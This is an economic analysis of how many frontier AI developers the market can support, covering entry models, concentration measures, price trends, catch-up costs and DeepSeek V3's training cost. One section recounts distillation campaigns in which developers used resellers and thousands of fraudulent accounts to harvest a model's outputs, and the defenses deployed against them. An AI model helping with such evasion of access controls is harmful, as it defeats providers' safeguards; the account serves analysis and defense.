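A startup that can rent enough chips for a final training run still has to earn back the cost of the run and the research behind it. How many developers can do this depends on how much customers spend, how large the fixed costs are and how hard the developers compete. Standard economic theory suggests that only a few can survive at today's costs and that a larger market may not add many more, but the few that survive can't necessarily charge what they like.

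### Average cost

A developer's research compute, research staff and final training runs cost the same however many people use the model, while the cost of inference grows with use. If *F* is the fixed cost, *q* the number of customers and *c* the cost of serving one of them, then:

$$\text{average cost} = \frac{F}{q} + c$$

Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year on new models and $20 a year to serve each customer. The one with 100 million customers has an average annual cost of $120 per customer, and the one with 500 million has an average of $40. At a price of $60 a year, the larger developer makes $10 billion a year and the smaller one loses $6 billion, even if their models are equally good.

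Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. In this example, a single developer could serve all 600 million customers for $22 billion, while the two together spend $32 billion. But a natural monopoly can still have several firms, because customers may want different products.

Serving more customers can also become more expensive when chips are scarce. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), a study of how software developers choose between language models, suggests that limited capacity may keep any one provider from capturing the whole market. Consistent with this, Anthropic had to rent about half of its computing at higher short-term prices in the third quarter of 2026.

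### How many firms can cover their costs

The standard entry model assumes that customers spend a fixed total *S* each year on the same product from *N* identical firms. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, give its result, which takes two steps to derive. Each firm gets 1/*N* of total sales. After paying to serve its customers, it keeps 1/*N* of that revenue, because more sellers push the price closer to cost. Before fixed costs, each firm therefore earns:

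$$\frac{S}{N} \times \frac{1}{N} = \frac{S}{N^2}$$

Firms enter as long as this covers the fixed cost *F*, so the number that can survive is:

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{S}{F}}$$

| Customer spending (*S*) | Fixed cost per firm (*F*) | √(*S*/*F*) | Firms that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $10 billion | 3.2 | 3 |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | 10 | 10 |
| $400 billion | $10 billion | 6.3 | 6 |
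| $1 trillion | $100 billion | 3.2 | 3 |

In the first row, three firms earn $11.1 billion each before fixed costs. If a fourth entered, each would earn only $6.3 billion, less than its fixed costs. Because of the square root, the market has to quadruple for the number of firms to double. In the last row, customer spending and fixed costs are both ten times as high as in the first, and the number of firms is the same.

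The model gives about two producers for frontier AI in late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $108 billion a year. If two-thirds of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill went to research, as in the first half of the year, its research compute cost about $26 billion a year. The square root of 108/26 is about 2, and counting research staff as a fixed cost would lower the result.

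More than two developers are at or near the frontier, partly because the market is larger than those two companies' revenue. The model also assumes tougher price competition than Anthropic seems to face. In the model, two identical firms would each keep half of their revenue after paying the costs of serving customers, but Anthropic kept about 82% in the first half of 2026 after subtracting only inference costs. At that margin, $108 billion of spending would support three firms with Anthropic's research costs.

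In the model, a firm that cannot cover its costs leaves the market, but in practice investors can keep it running. OpenAI's revenue covered only 38% of its operating expenses in 2025, and investors paid for much of the rest because they expected a much larger market later. Google and Meta can likewise subsidise their models with advertising revenue. There may therefore be more developers today than customers alone could support.

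### Why a larger market may not add many firms

The entry model treats the fixed cost as given, like the price of a factory. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton studied industries where firms choose how much to spend on attracting customers, for example through advertising or research. An advantage over rivals is worth more in a larger market, so firms spend more as the market grows. Sutton calls this spending an endogenous sunk cost. It is endogenous because competition determines its size, and sunk because a firm can't recover it if it leaves the market.

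Polo (2019), in *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, sets out a simple version with a fixed price. Firm *i*'s share of the market depends on its spending, *A*, relative to everyone else's:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{A_i^{\gamma}}{\sum_j A_j^{\gamma}}$$

The parameter γ measures how strongly customers respond to the results of that spending. If γ is 1 or less, the number of firms keeps rising as the market grows. If γ is above 1, the number of firms never exceeds γ/(γ − 1), however large the market becomes.

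At γ = 1.5, for example, the market supports at most three firms. The model gives 2.1 firms when the industry's total margin is 10 times the basic cost of entry, 2.8 at 100 times, and 3.0 at 1,000 times. In a very large market, each of the three would spend nearly all of its share of the margin on competing with the other two.

One condition for this result is that spending improves the product, and frontier AI clearly meets it. There is also good evidence that buyers reward quality. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) studied weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to most models through one connection. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation advantage in capability multiplies a model's share of use by about 15.

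Combining that estimate with Polo's formula gives a rough ceiling on the number of firms. If a developer has to spend ten times as much to gain one standard deviation, γ is about 1.2 and the ceiling is six firms. If five times as much is enough, the ceiling is two. If it takes twenty times as much, γ is below 1 and there is no ceiling. Nobody outside the developers can say with much confidence which multiple is closest, and the answer changes as methods improve. Sutton's mechanism plausibly applies to frontier AI, but the theory alone doesn't determine the ceiling.

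The mechanism is strongest when better quality comes from fixed spending rather than from spending more on each sale. Frontier AI only partly meets this condition, because models that write out long intermediate steps get some of their quality from spending on inference, which rises with use. The fixed costs are also only partly sunk, because a developer leaving the market would get little for an outdated model but could rent out or sell any chips it owned.

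### The natural-monopoly argument

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, applied the average-cost argument to AI when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals. (Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many uses.) They concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, because training is expensive, serving each customer is cheap, and data, talent and computing power are scarce. They expected intense competition in the market for less capable models. They suggested that governments might need to regulate the leading developers somewhat like public utilities.

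The market changed quickly. By November 2024, when Korinek and Vipra published a revised analysis in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4. Users comparing answers from the two top-ranked models, OpenAI's and Google's, would prefer OpenAI's only about 55% of the time. OpenAI had also cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in under 20 months.

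Korinek and Vipra now described competition as fierce, but they kept the structural argument. Rising development costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, while market growth increases it. They could not tell whether development costs (*F* in the entry model) or the market (*S*) would grow faster.

The figures since then don't show *F* clearly growing faster than the market. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew about 42-fold and its computing costs about 11-fold. At OpenAI, both have roughly tripled each year. But a company can gain revenue by taking customers from rivals, so Anthropic's revenue growth probably overstates the market's growth.

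Korinek and Vipra also warn that early competition may not last. In many digital markets, a large number of entrants lost money for years before a shake-out left one or a few very profitable firms. They see early signs of this in AI. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a well-funded developer, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google made similar deals with the startups Adept and Character.ai.

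The most direct reply is Goldstein and Salib's *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). They argue that a model as good as the leader's costs far less to train six months later, so competition quickly turns each advance into a cheap commodity. They also think user data matters less than it did, because developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning in virtual environments where software can check the answers. Both developments came after most of the work predicting monopoly.

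Goldstein and Salib's point about followers is a good reason to doubt that one company could overcharge for ordinary AI services for long. It is a much weaker answer to the concern that few companies can build the best model. They count only three or perhaps four companies at the front, and accept that getting there takes huge fixed costs. Reinforcement learning doesn't remove those costs, because developers have to build the environments and pay for the models' many attempts in them.

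### Switching and obsolescence

On OpenRouter, a customer can switch models by changing one line of text. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of revenue there halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% within a year. Newer models from rivals took about four-fifths of the lost share, or about two-thirds under a different definition of the frontier.

Such quick obsolescence helps newcomers, because no developer can rely on an old model for long. But newcomers must also pay the fixed cost repeatedly. Established developers have an advantage, since much of what they learn carries over to their next model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this carried-over capability loses only about 40% to 50% of its value each year.

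A model's falling share also makes its developer's position look weaker than it is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025. Anthropic then released a newer version, and the older model lost three-quarters of its share within a month. Because the marketplace grew so fast, the typical frontier model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than before, despite its much smaller share.

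OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch. Large companies with negotiated contracts don't appear in its data, and they probably switch more slowly. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that a growing number of firms used several models, but that most still concentrated their use on one. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that switching could become harder even as prices fall, because AI agents build up memory and connections to tools that are specific to one provider.

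Customers' needs also differ, which leaves room for developers that don't have the best model overall. Demirer and colleagues found no model that dominated every use. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a frontier model's share of use halved in nine weeks for programming and in seven months for role-play, and did not decline for translation. A developer could perhaps survive on translation with an older model, but probably not on programming, which accounts for half of the use that OpenRouter classifies.

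A large enough price difference can lead many customers to switch to cheaper models. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed-weight models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic in mid-2025, although they cost far more than open-weight ones. By July 2026, closed-weight models from the four leading American developers handled 23%. The two figures cover different groups of developers and measure text processed, not revenue, so comparing them overstates how much revenue the leaders lost to cheaper rivals.

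### Measures of concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for language-model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from 2.2 equal-sized firms to 4.8. Du calls the market moderately concentrated, but uses the 2,500 threshold for high concentration, which American authorities lowered to 1,800 in 2023. By the current threshold, the market is still highly concentrated. The four largest firms had 81% of it.

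*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains, gives a far lower index of about 490 for 2025, equivalent to about 20 developers of equal size. The difference arises largely because it counts the organisations producing frontier models, not their sales. Its sample has 164 frontier models for that year, so many can't have been close to the best available. Du's measure is more relevant to who can recover a large fixed cost, though its market shares are rough.

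The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts the developers that offer the best performance available at some price. Their number rose from two to eight over three years, and developers typically stayed in the group for only a few months. A developer can qualify with a cheap, fairly weak model, so these figures are better evidence of competition for customers than of how many developers can reach the highest capability.

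### What prices show

The OECD estimates that the price of using a language model of constant quality fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Zhang and colleagues put the decline at about 71% a year on OpenRouter. Almost all of that decline came from new models that offered more for the money, because developers rarely changed the prices of existing models. Weighted by use, the prices of existing models rose by about 11% a year.

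Anthropic's accounts show something similar. Price cuts and discounts together took about $600 million from its revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026. The price cuts came with new model versions, according to Nolan. Revenue grew by $5.4 billion, so it would have grown by about $6 billion if customers had bought the same amount at the old prices. The $600 million is slightly more than the company's operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, so price competition was strong enough to affect whether Anthropic made a profit, though the company was still growing very quickly.

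Developers may have market power even when their prices are falling, because their costs may have fallen even faster. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra noted that the leading developers' prices seemed to barely cover the cost of serving customers. That is no longer true of Anthropic, which spent less than a fifth of its revenue on inference in the first half of 2026. Yet its total revenue for the first nine months of 2026 fell slightly short of its operating expenses. This roughly matches the entry model, in which each sale earns a healthy margin that mostly goes to fixed costs.

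How much business a developer gains by cutting prices is uncertain. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10%. The smaller figure comes from comparing different models, and since better models tend to cost more, it probably understates the effect of price.

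### User data, distribution and AI-assisted research

Three advantages that don't depend on the cost of a training run could help today's leaders extend their lead. The first is data from users. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a theoretical market in which using a model builds experience that makes the same model cheaper to adapt later, which favours the incumbent. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) argues that competition authorities have overstated concerns about data advantages.

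The sceptics seem to have the better case for now. Korinek and Vipra worry about concentration in general, but they say user data is not the main source of improvements. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* adds that Google once had far more search data than Microsoft, whereas the gap between frontier developers and open-weight models is much smaller. It also says coding could be an exception, and coding is a very large part of the market.

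Distribution looks like a more durable advantage. Google can put its models into Gmail, and Microsoft can put AI into Office, where people come across it without choosing a supplier. Distribution is a complementary asset, meaning infrastructure or a capability that an entrant needs besides the technology itself. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect control of such assets to produce a concentrated market. OpenRouter's data can't be used to test the effect of distribution, because everyone there chooses from the same list.

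AI-assisted research could matter most in the long run. Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which the developer with the best internal model makes faster progress on the next one and pulls further ahead. The OECD found that the leaders' positions were still changing every few months, which suggests that this effect was not yet strong. This is only weak evidence about the future, because the OECD's data end in April 2026 and developers have come to rely much more on AI agents since then.

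### Few producers can still compete hard

Strong competition can leave a market with few firms. Polo points out that, for a given level of fixed costs, tougher price competition leaves fewer firms able to cover them. In the extreme case, two developers with identical models would cut prices until they only just covered the cost of inference. Neither could then pay for its research, so one would eventually have to leave the market.

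According to the theory of contestable markets, even a single producer may have to keep its prices low if an outsider could enter quickly, undercut it and leave without losing its investment. Frontier AI fails the last condition, because a company that leaves cannot recover the money it spent on training. Very rich entrants can still succeed, as xAI did when it reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. But the threat of such expensive entry restrains prices much less than existing rivals do.

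Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power is even desirable, because developers invest in new AI models in the hope of earning more than their costs. Zhang and colleagues offer some support with an economic model in which developers invest less than would be best for society, because customers receive much of the benefit of a better AI model without paying for it. This result assumes that developers don't change their investment plans in response to one another, a large assumption for an industry often described as a race.

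Ford and Stern similarly conclude that customers can become better off as concentration increases, using a numerical example based on Sutton's theory. Once the market is large enough for firms to start competing on quality, the number of firms slowly falls and the price rises, but quality rises faster, so customers get more for their money. The numbers are illustrative and unrelated to AI.

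## How later developers reach the same result for less

If a model's final training run costs $1 billion today, matching it in two years will probably cost less than $200 million, and perhaps only a few million. Chips are getting cheaper, training methods are improving, and a later developer can copy some of what the first one had to discover. But the first developer also gets the cheaper chips and better methods, so it has usually trained a better model by then.

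| What the follower uses | What it saves | What it must still pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | Part of the price of each operation | Just as many operations |
| Better algorithms and data | Many of the operations | Engineers who can apply them |
| Published or leaked ideas | The experiments that led to the idea | Making the idea work in its own models |
| Knowing that a result is possible | Work on goals that might prove impossible | Finding a method |
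| Open-weight models | Pre-training | Post-training and inference |
| Distillation | Much of the work of producing training examples | A capable base model, the training itself and access to the stronger model |

### Cheaper chips

AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval 36% to 66%), according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. At that rate, the price of a given amount of computing halves every 1.7 years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) points to a similar rate over a longer period. It finds that the chips' speed in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years and their release prices doubled every 5.03 years, so speed per dollar grew about 41% a year.

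Some later developers benefit much less than others. In the second quarter of 2025, the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China under American export rules, delivered less than a fifth as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB200. In late 2025, Google got about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar from its own TPU v6e as buyers got from Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin. Developers that rent chips depend on rental prices, which rose in early 2026 even though chips were improving.

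### Better algorithms and data

Better training methods probably save more than cheaper chips do. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes a guess that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The central estimates in the studies it collects range from threefold to 20-fold a year.

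The range of estimates is wide because outsiders have little data. One common method is to pick a capability score, find the models that reached it with the least computation at each date, and measure how quickly that minimum fell. With only a few models, this can give absurd results. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the computation. Extrapolated over a year, that would imply a 244-million-fold improvement. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its headline figure from one way of weighting such trends.

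*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the lower estimates of 3 to 4 times a year measure different things, although they appear to agree. One of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is for the cost of running models, not training them.

A follower also can't use improvements that other developers keep secret. Mertens and colleagues estimate that improvements shared across the field cut the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly threefold a year. Individual developers' own methods also made a large difference. Among smaller models, some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their computing as others.

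Much of the improvement may come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared model designs and training texts from 2019 with those from 2025 in small-scale tests, and found that the newer texts saved more computation than the newer designs. This helps later developers because anyone can download some of the best collections of web text. They benefit less when using the newest methods. Epoch AI says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including the virtual environments they use for reinforcement learning.

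### A $1 billion run two years later

If software improves by a factor of *g* each year and chips by a factor of 1.49, the cost of matching a $1 billion run after two years is:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\$1 \text{ billion}}{1.49^2 \times g^2}$$

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest rate of software progress in the table, with training data and model size held fixed.

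| Yearly software gain (*g*) | What the rate covers | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: only chips improve | $450 million |
| 1.6 | Algorithms, at fixed data and model size | $176 million |
| 3 | Improvements shared across the field | $50 million |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess for all software progress | $4.5 million |

The third row seems the most reasonable for a follower that doesn't copy from a stronger model. The tenfold rate probably includes some savings from distillation and from methods that leaders keep to themselves. Pilz and colleagues describe a real case in which the cost fell more slowly. They estimate that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million at cloud prices. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that price, while the third row implies a twentieth.

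All of these figures cover only the final training run. At the ratios seen at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, a developer that spent $50 million on the final run would spend $220 million to $520 million on research compute in total.

### Borrowed ideas and open-weight models

Most of a leading developer's research compute goes to experiments, so learning the results could save a follower more than cheaper chips do. According to Denain and Wu, followers read papers and hear rumours, study how a leading model behaves to work out how it was built, or learn that something can be done. Each of these narrows the range of experiments a follower needs to run. Even a secretive developer reveals what can be done when it launches a product.

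The results of large experiments are especially useful to later developers. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small models but fail in large ones. A later developer that learns which ideas worked in large models can skip many expensive tests. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps) all came from OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of computing power. It predicts that developers with less computing power will find new methods more slowly, so copying is important to them.

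Leading developers now publish much less about how they build their models. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think such ideas now spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change companies.

A developer can avoid pre-training by starting from an open-weight model, though it then depends on how good that model is. It can also train on examples the model generates. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines Lab pre-trained its model Inkling itself but began fine-tuning it on examples generated by Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It could do this legally, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models' outputs this way. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, suggests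 that open models may be easier to learn from because developers can modify them.

### Distillation and the MiniMax disclosure

Distillation originally meant training a smaller "student" model to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to their models usually don't reveal all those probabilities. People now mostly use the term to mean training on a stronger model's written answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says "synthetic data" would be a better name for this.

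The savings can be large. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's language model BERT with 3% of the training computation. But the 3% doesn't include the computation used to train BERT, which somebody had to pay for first.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of copying from Claude. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. They then sent huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at particular skills. MiniMax concentrated on coding and using software tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished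 answer.

Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so the copying could closely follow the frontier. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee, according to Just Security.

Thirteen million exchanges are too few to replace pre-training. If each contained 5,000 tokens, which is only a guess, they would total 65 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the 14 trillion that a model with 700 billion parameters needs under the usual rule of thumb. They are useful for post-training, where a fairly small number of good examples can teach a model a lot.

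Sources disagree about how much the Chinese developers gained from American models. Anthropic says their progress depends "in significant part" on these models, and uses this to argue for export controls, so it has an interest in the answer. Beren Millidge (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that a stronger model's outputs are a very good way to start reasoning training, but thinks they are far from the main source of Chinese progress. MiniMax used a high share of its research compute on final training runs, which is consistent with copying but only weak evidence of it.

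### What copying transfers

Research suggests that distillation works well for specific skills. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) trained small Qwen models on step-by-step answers from the 9-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. The students improved on all five reasoning tasks selected for this test. The smaller teacher produced better students on only one task, so a teacher much stronger than its student is usually not a problem.

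General ability is harder to copy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up its style, but adding more examples did little to improve them on tasks the examples didn't cover. Starting from a better base model helped much more. The experiment predates training on long chains of reasoning, so it probably understates what a later developer can copy now.

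A student model can also perform well but behave differently from its teacher. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that compressing a model can change its social biases in ways that ordinary tests miss. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) found that training on a teacher's outputs made the two models harder to tell apart but did not remove all detectable differences. Anthropic warns that safeguards, such as refusing to help with biological weapons, are unlikely to carry over to the student.

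Anthropic has responded by using software to look for suspicious patterns of use and sharing its findings with other developers and cloud companies. It has also tightened checks on the education, research and startup accounts that copiers often exploited, and it is trying to make Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers. These measures probably won't stop copying completely. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned.

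### Why cheaper training doesn't remove the lead

Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a training run and a follower spends $50 million, and chips and shared methods together become 20 times as efficient over two years. The follower can now reach the leader's old level for another $50 million, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. If the leader spends another $1 billion, it reaches a level that would have cost $20 billion at the start, which they call the performance effect. The leader still has 20 times as much effective computing as the follower.

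In practice, leaders have also increased their budgets. The record amount spent on a final training run has roughly doubled each year since GPT-4. If the leader's spending grows at that rate, it spends $4 billion on its next run and has 80 times as much effective computing as the follower.

The basic version of Pilz and colleagues' model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that all developers get the same improvements, and that they can use only models they train themselves. The first two assumptions understate the leader's advantage, because leaders spend more each year and keep some methods secret. The third overstates it, because followers can copy from a leader's model or build on an open one.

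A leading developer's advantage matters little on tasks with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits. On other tasks, that developer reaches each new capability first and may face no competition for a while.

### Whether small developers will converge on the leaders

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that diminishing returns to computing will eventually leave even the fastest-growing developer with little advantage. It compares a "meek" developer, which spends $1,000 on every training run, with a leader that starts at the same amount and increases its spending 3.57-fold a year. Both get chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold.

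In their scaling law, the part of the loss that more computation can remove is 1070 *C*⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵, where *C* is the effective computation. With a starting budget of 10²⁰ FLOP, the gap in loss after *t* years is:

$$\Delta L = 0.85 \left(3.92^{-0.155t} - 14.0^{-0.155t}\right)$$

Here 3.92 is the meek developer's yearly growth in effective computation (1.4 × 2.8), and 14.0 is the leader's.

| Years | Leader's spending on a run | Gap in loss |
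|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 |

The gap grows for about three years and then shrinks slowly. After ten years, it is still about as large as the gain that Besiroglu and colleagues' formula predicts from using a hundred times as much computation. The gap takes 20 years to nearly close, and by then the leader would be spending roughly the world's entire annual output on one training run. The leader's spending growth would have to slow long before that, which would also help the meek developer catch up.

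The assumed rates for chips and algorithms are close to current estimates. The assumed 3.57-fold growth in the leader's spending is faster than spending has recently grown, so the real gap may be smaller. The most doubtful assumption is that both developers' models learn to predict the same fixed body of text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which now account for much of the progress. Their data are inconclusive. Models that are cheap to run had moved closer to the best on MMLU-Pro, but when they used the number of parameters as a rough stand-in for training budgets, the gap between small models and the best seemed to be steady or growing.

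A second paper from the same MIT research group, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), suggests that small developers don't get the full benefit of better algorithms. The researchers tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and measured how much more computation it then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the literature kept the total below 100-fold.

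Most of the remaining gain appeared only at larger scale. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extrapolating to the scale of notable 2023 models put its advantage at 352 times. A better rule for dividing computation between parameters and data multiplied efficiency by a further 3.7 at that scale. The total gain was about 3,360-fold, and these two changes accounted for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped large developers more than small ones.

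The largest model tested in the study had only 29 million parameters, so the result depends on a very long extrapolation. The study also included no experiments on data and covered no innovations after 2023. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but thinks improved data is a better explanation for recent progress, since capabilities improved in the past year without much growth in training computation.

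Other replies from 2026 disagree about how long the advantage of scale will last. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that efficiency doubled every 13 months for a developer that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP and every 7 months for one that kept scaling up, though it uses higher figures than the current version of the paper gives. It adds that the paper may understate the bias, because the gains from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, also seem to grow with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts the bias but suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If so, researchers with fixed budgets might find different ones.

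The bias toward large training runs probably matters less to a well-funded follower than to a university. At the usual prices, $50 million buys a run of about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 2,000 times the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate the 352-fold gain. A follower spending that much gets most of the benefit, though the leader may get more.

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that developers' scores converge on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of test questions a model answers correctly, as long as shared progress continues. Convergence takes longer if algorithms favour large scale, but it still happens. On a measure without an upper limit, the leader may stay ahead forever.

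Their example compares two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and cares how often it is right. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible. For the first engineer, cheap and expensive models both approach 100% accuracy, so the difference between them disappears. For the second, the length of task a model can complete is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate at each step. If the error rate falls with computation as loss does in the convergence paper, a constant hundredfold lead in computing allows tasks about twice as long, however good both models become.

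Small developers can expect to catch up on tasks where a model only needs to be good enough, while the leaders may keep an advantage in long or competitive tasks. This seems the best answer to the dispute, though Fogelson and colleagues warn that even catching up could take a long time.

### When leaders withhold their best models

Many of a follower's savings depend on access to the leader's model. If nobody outside the company can use the model, followers can't train on its answers or study its behaviour. If the leader holds the model back for six months and hides its methods, followers lose six months of learning from it. In the earlier example, a follower that got no new ideas from outside and made no improvements of its own would pay up to $450 million instead of $50 million.

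A leading developer can keep the savings from distillation for itself by withholding a model from release and using it to improve the products it sells. Anthropic says that frontier developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from the larger GPT-4.5.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that delaying or restricting models such as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable probably wouldn't change much. It predicts a temporary setback for the Chinese developers that rely on copying. These are mostly independent, because large companies such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data. Followers would still get cheaper chips, hire people from the leading developers and learn from announcements what is possible. Stealing a model's parameters would save almost the whole cost of developing it.

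A leader that withholds a model also gives up the revenue it could earn from customers using it. Anthropic relies on its customers to cover nearly all of its expenses, so it could hardly withhold its best models for long without another way to pay for research.

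## How far behind the lower-spending developers are

Several Chinese developers spend a small fraction of what OpenAI and Anthropic spend, but most estimates from 2026 put their best models three to eight months behind the best American ones. American export controls have also kept Chinese developers short of chips, so spending is not the only difference between the two groups.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

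The best-known challenge to the argument for concentration came from DeepSeek, a lab attached to a Chinese hedge fund. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training the V3 model at $5.576 million and reported results comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
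| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, so the $2 is an assumed rental price, not something it paid.

The number of chip-hours is plausible, though some people doubted it. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. At six operations per active parameter per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Doing that in 2.664 million chip-hours requires 35% utilisation, which is ordinary for a large run. The scaling formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* give a similar total, about 2.5 million chip-hours.

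The figure covers only the final training run. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change one part of a model at a time to see what that part contributes. It also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. At $30,000 per chip, including its share of the servers and network, the cluster would have cost about $61 million. If DeepSeek divided its computing as OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai did, its research compute cost $25 million to $58 million in total. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a separate DeepSeek model, R1, and 5,000 chip-hours are almost certainly too few to have trained R1 as well.

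A company starting from nothing would therefore have needed at least ten times the widely quoted figure. But the usual estimates for other models' final runs leave out the same things, so V3 still looks very cheap by comparison. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips and performed about as well or worse. At $2 an hour, Llama's training would cost $62 million, 11 times the figure for V3.

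DeepSeek showed with V3 that catching up could cost far less than most people had assumed, but not that a developer with a small budget could reach the frontier first. OpenAI had released GPT-4o seven months before V3 came out, and had announced o3, a much stronger reasoning model, six days before.

### DeepSeek since V3

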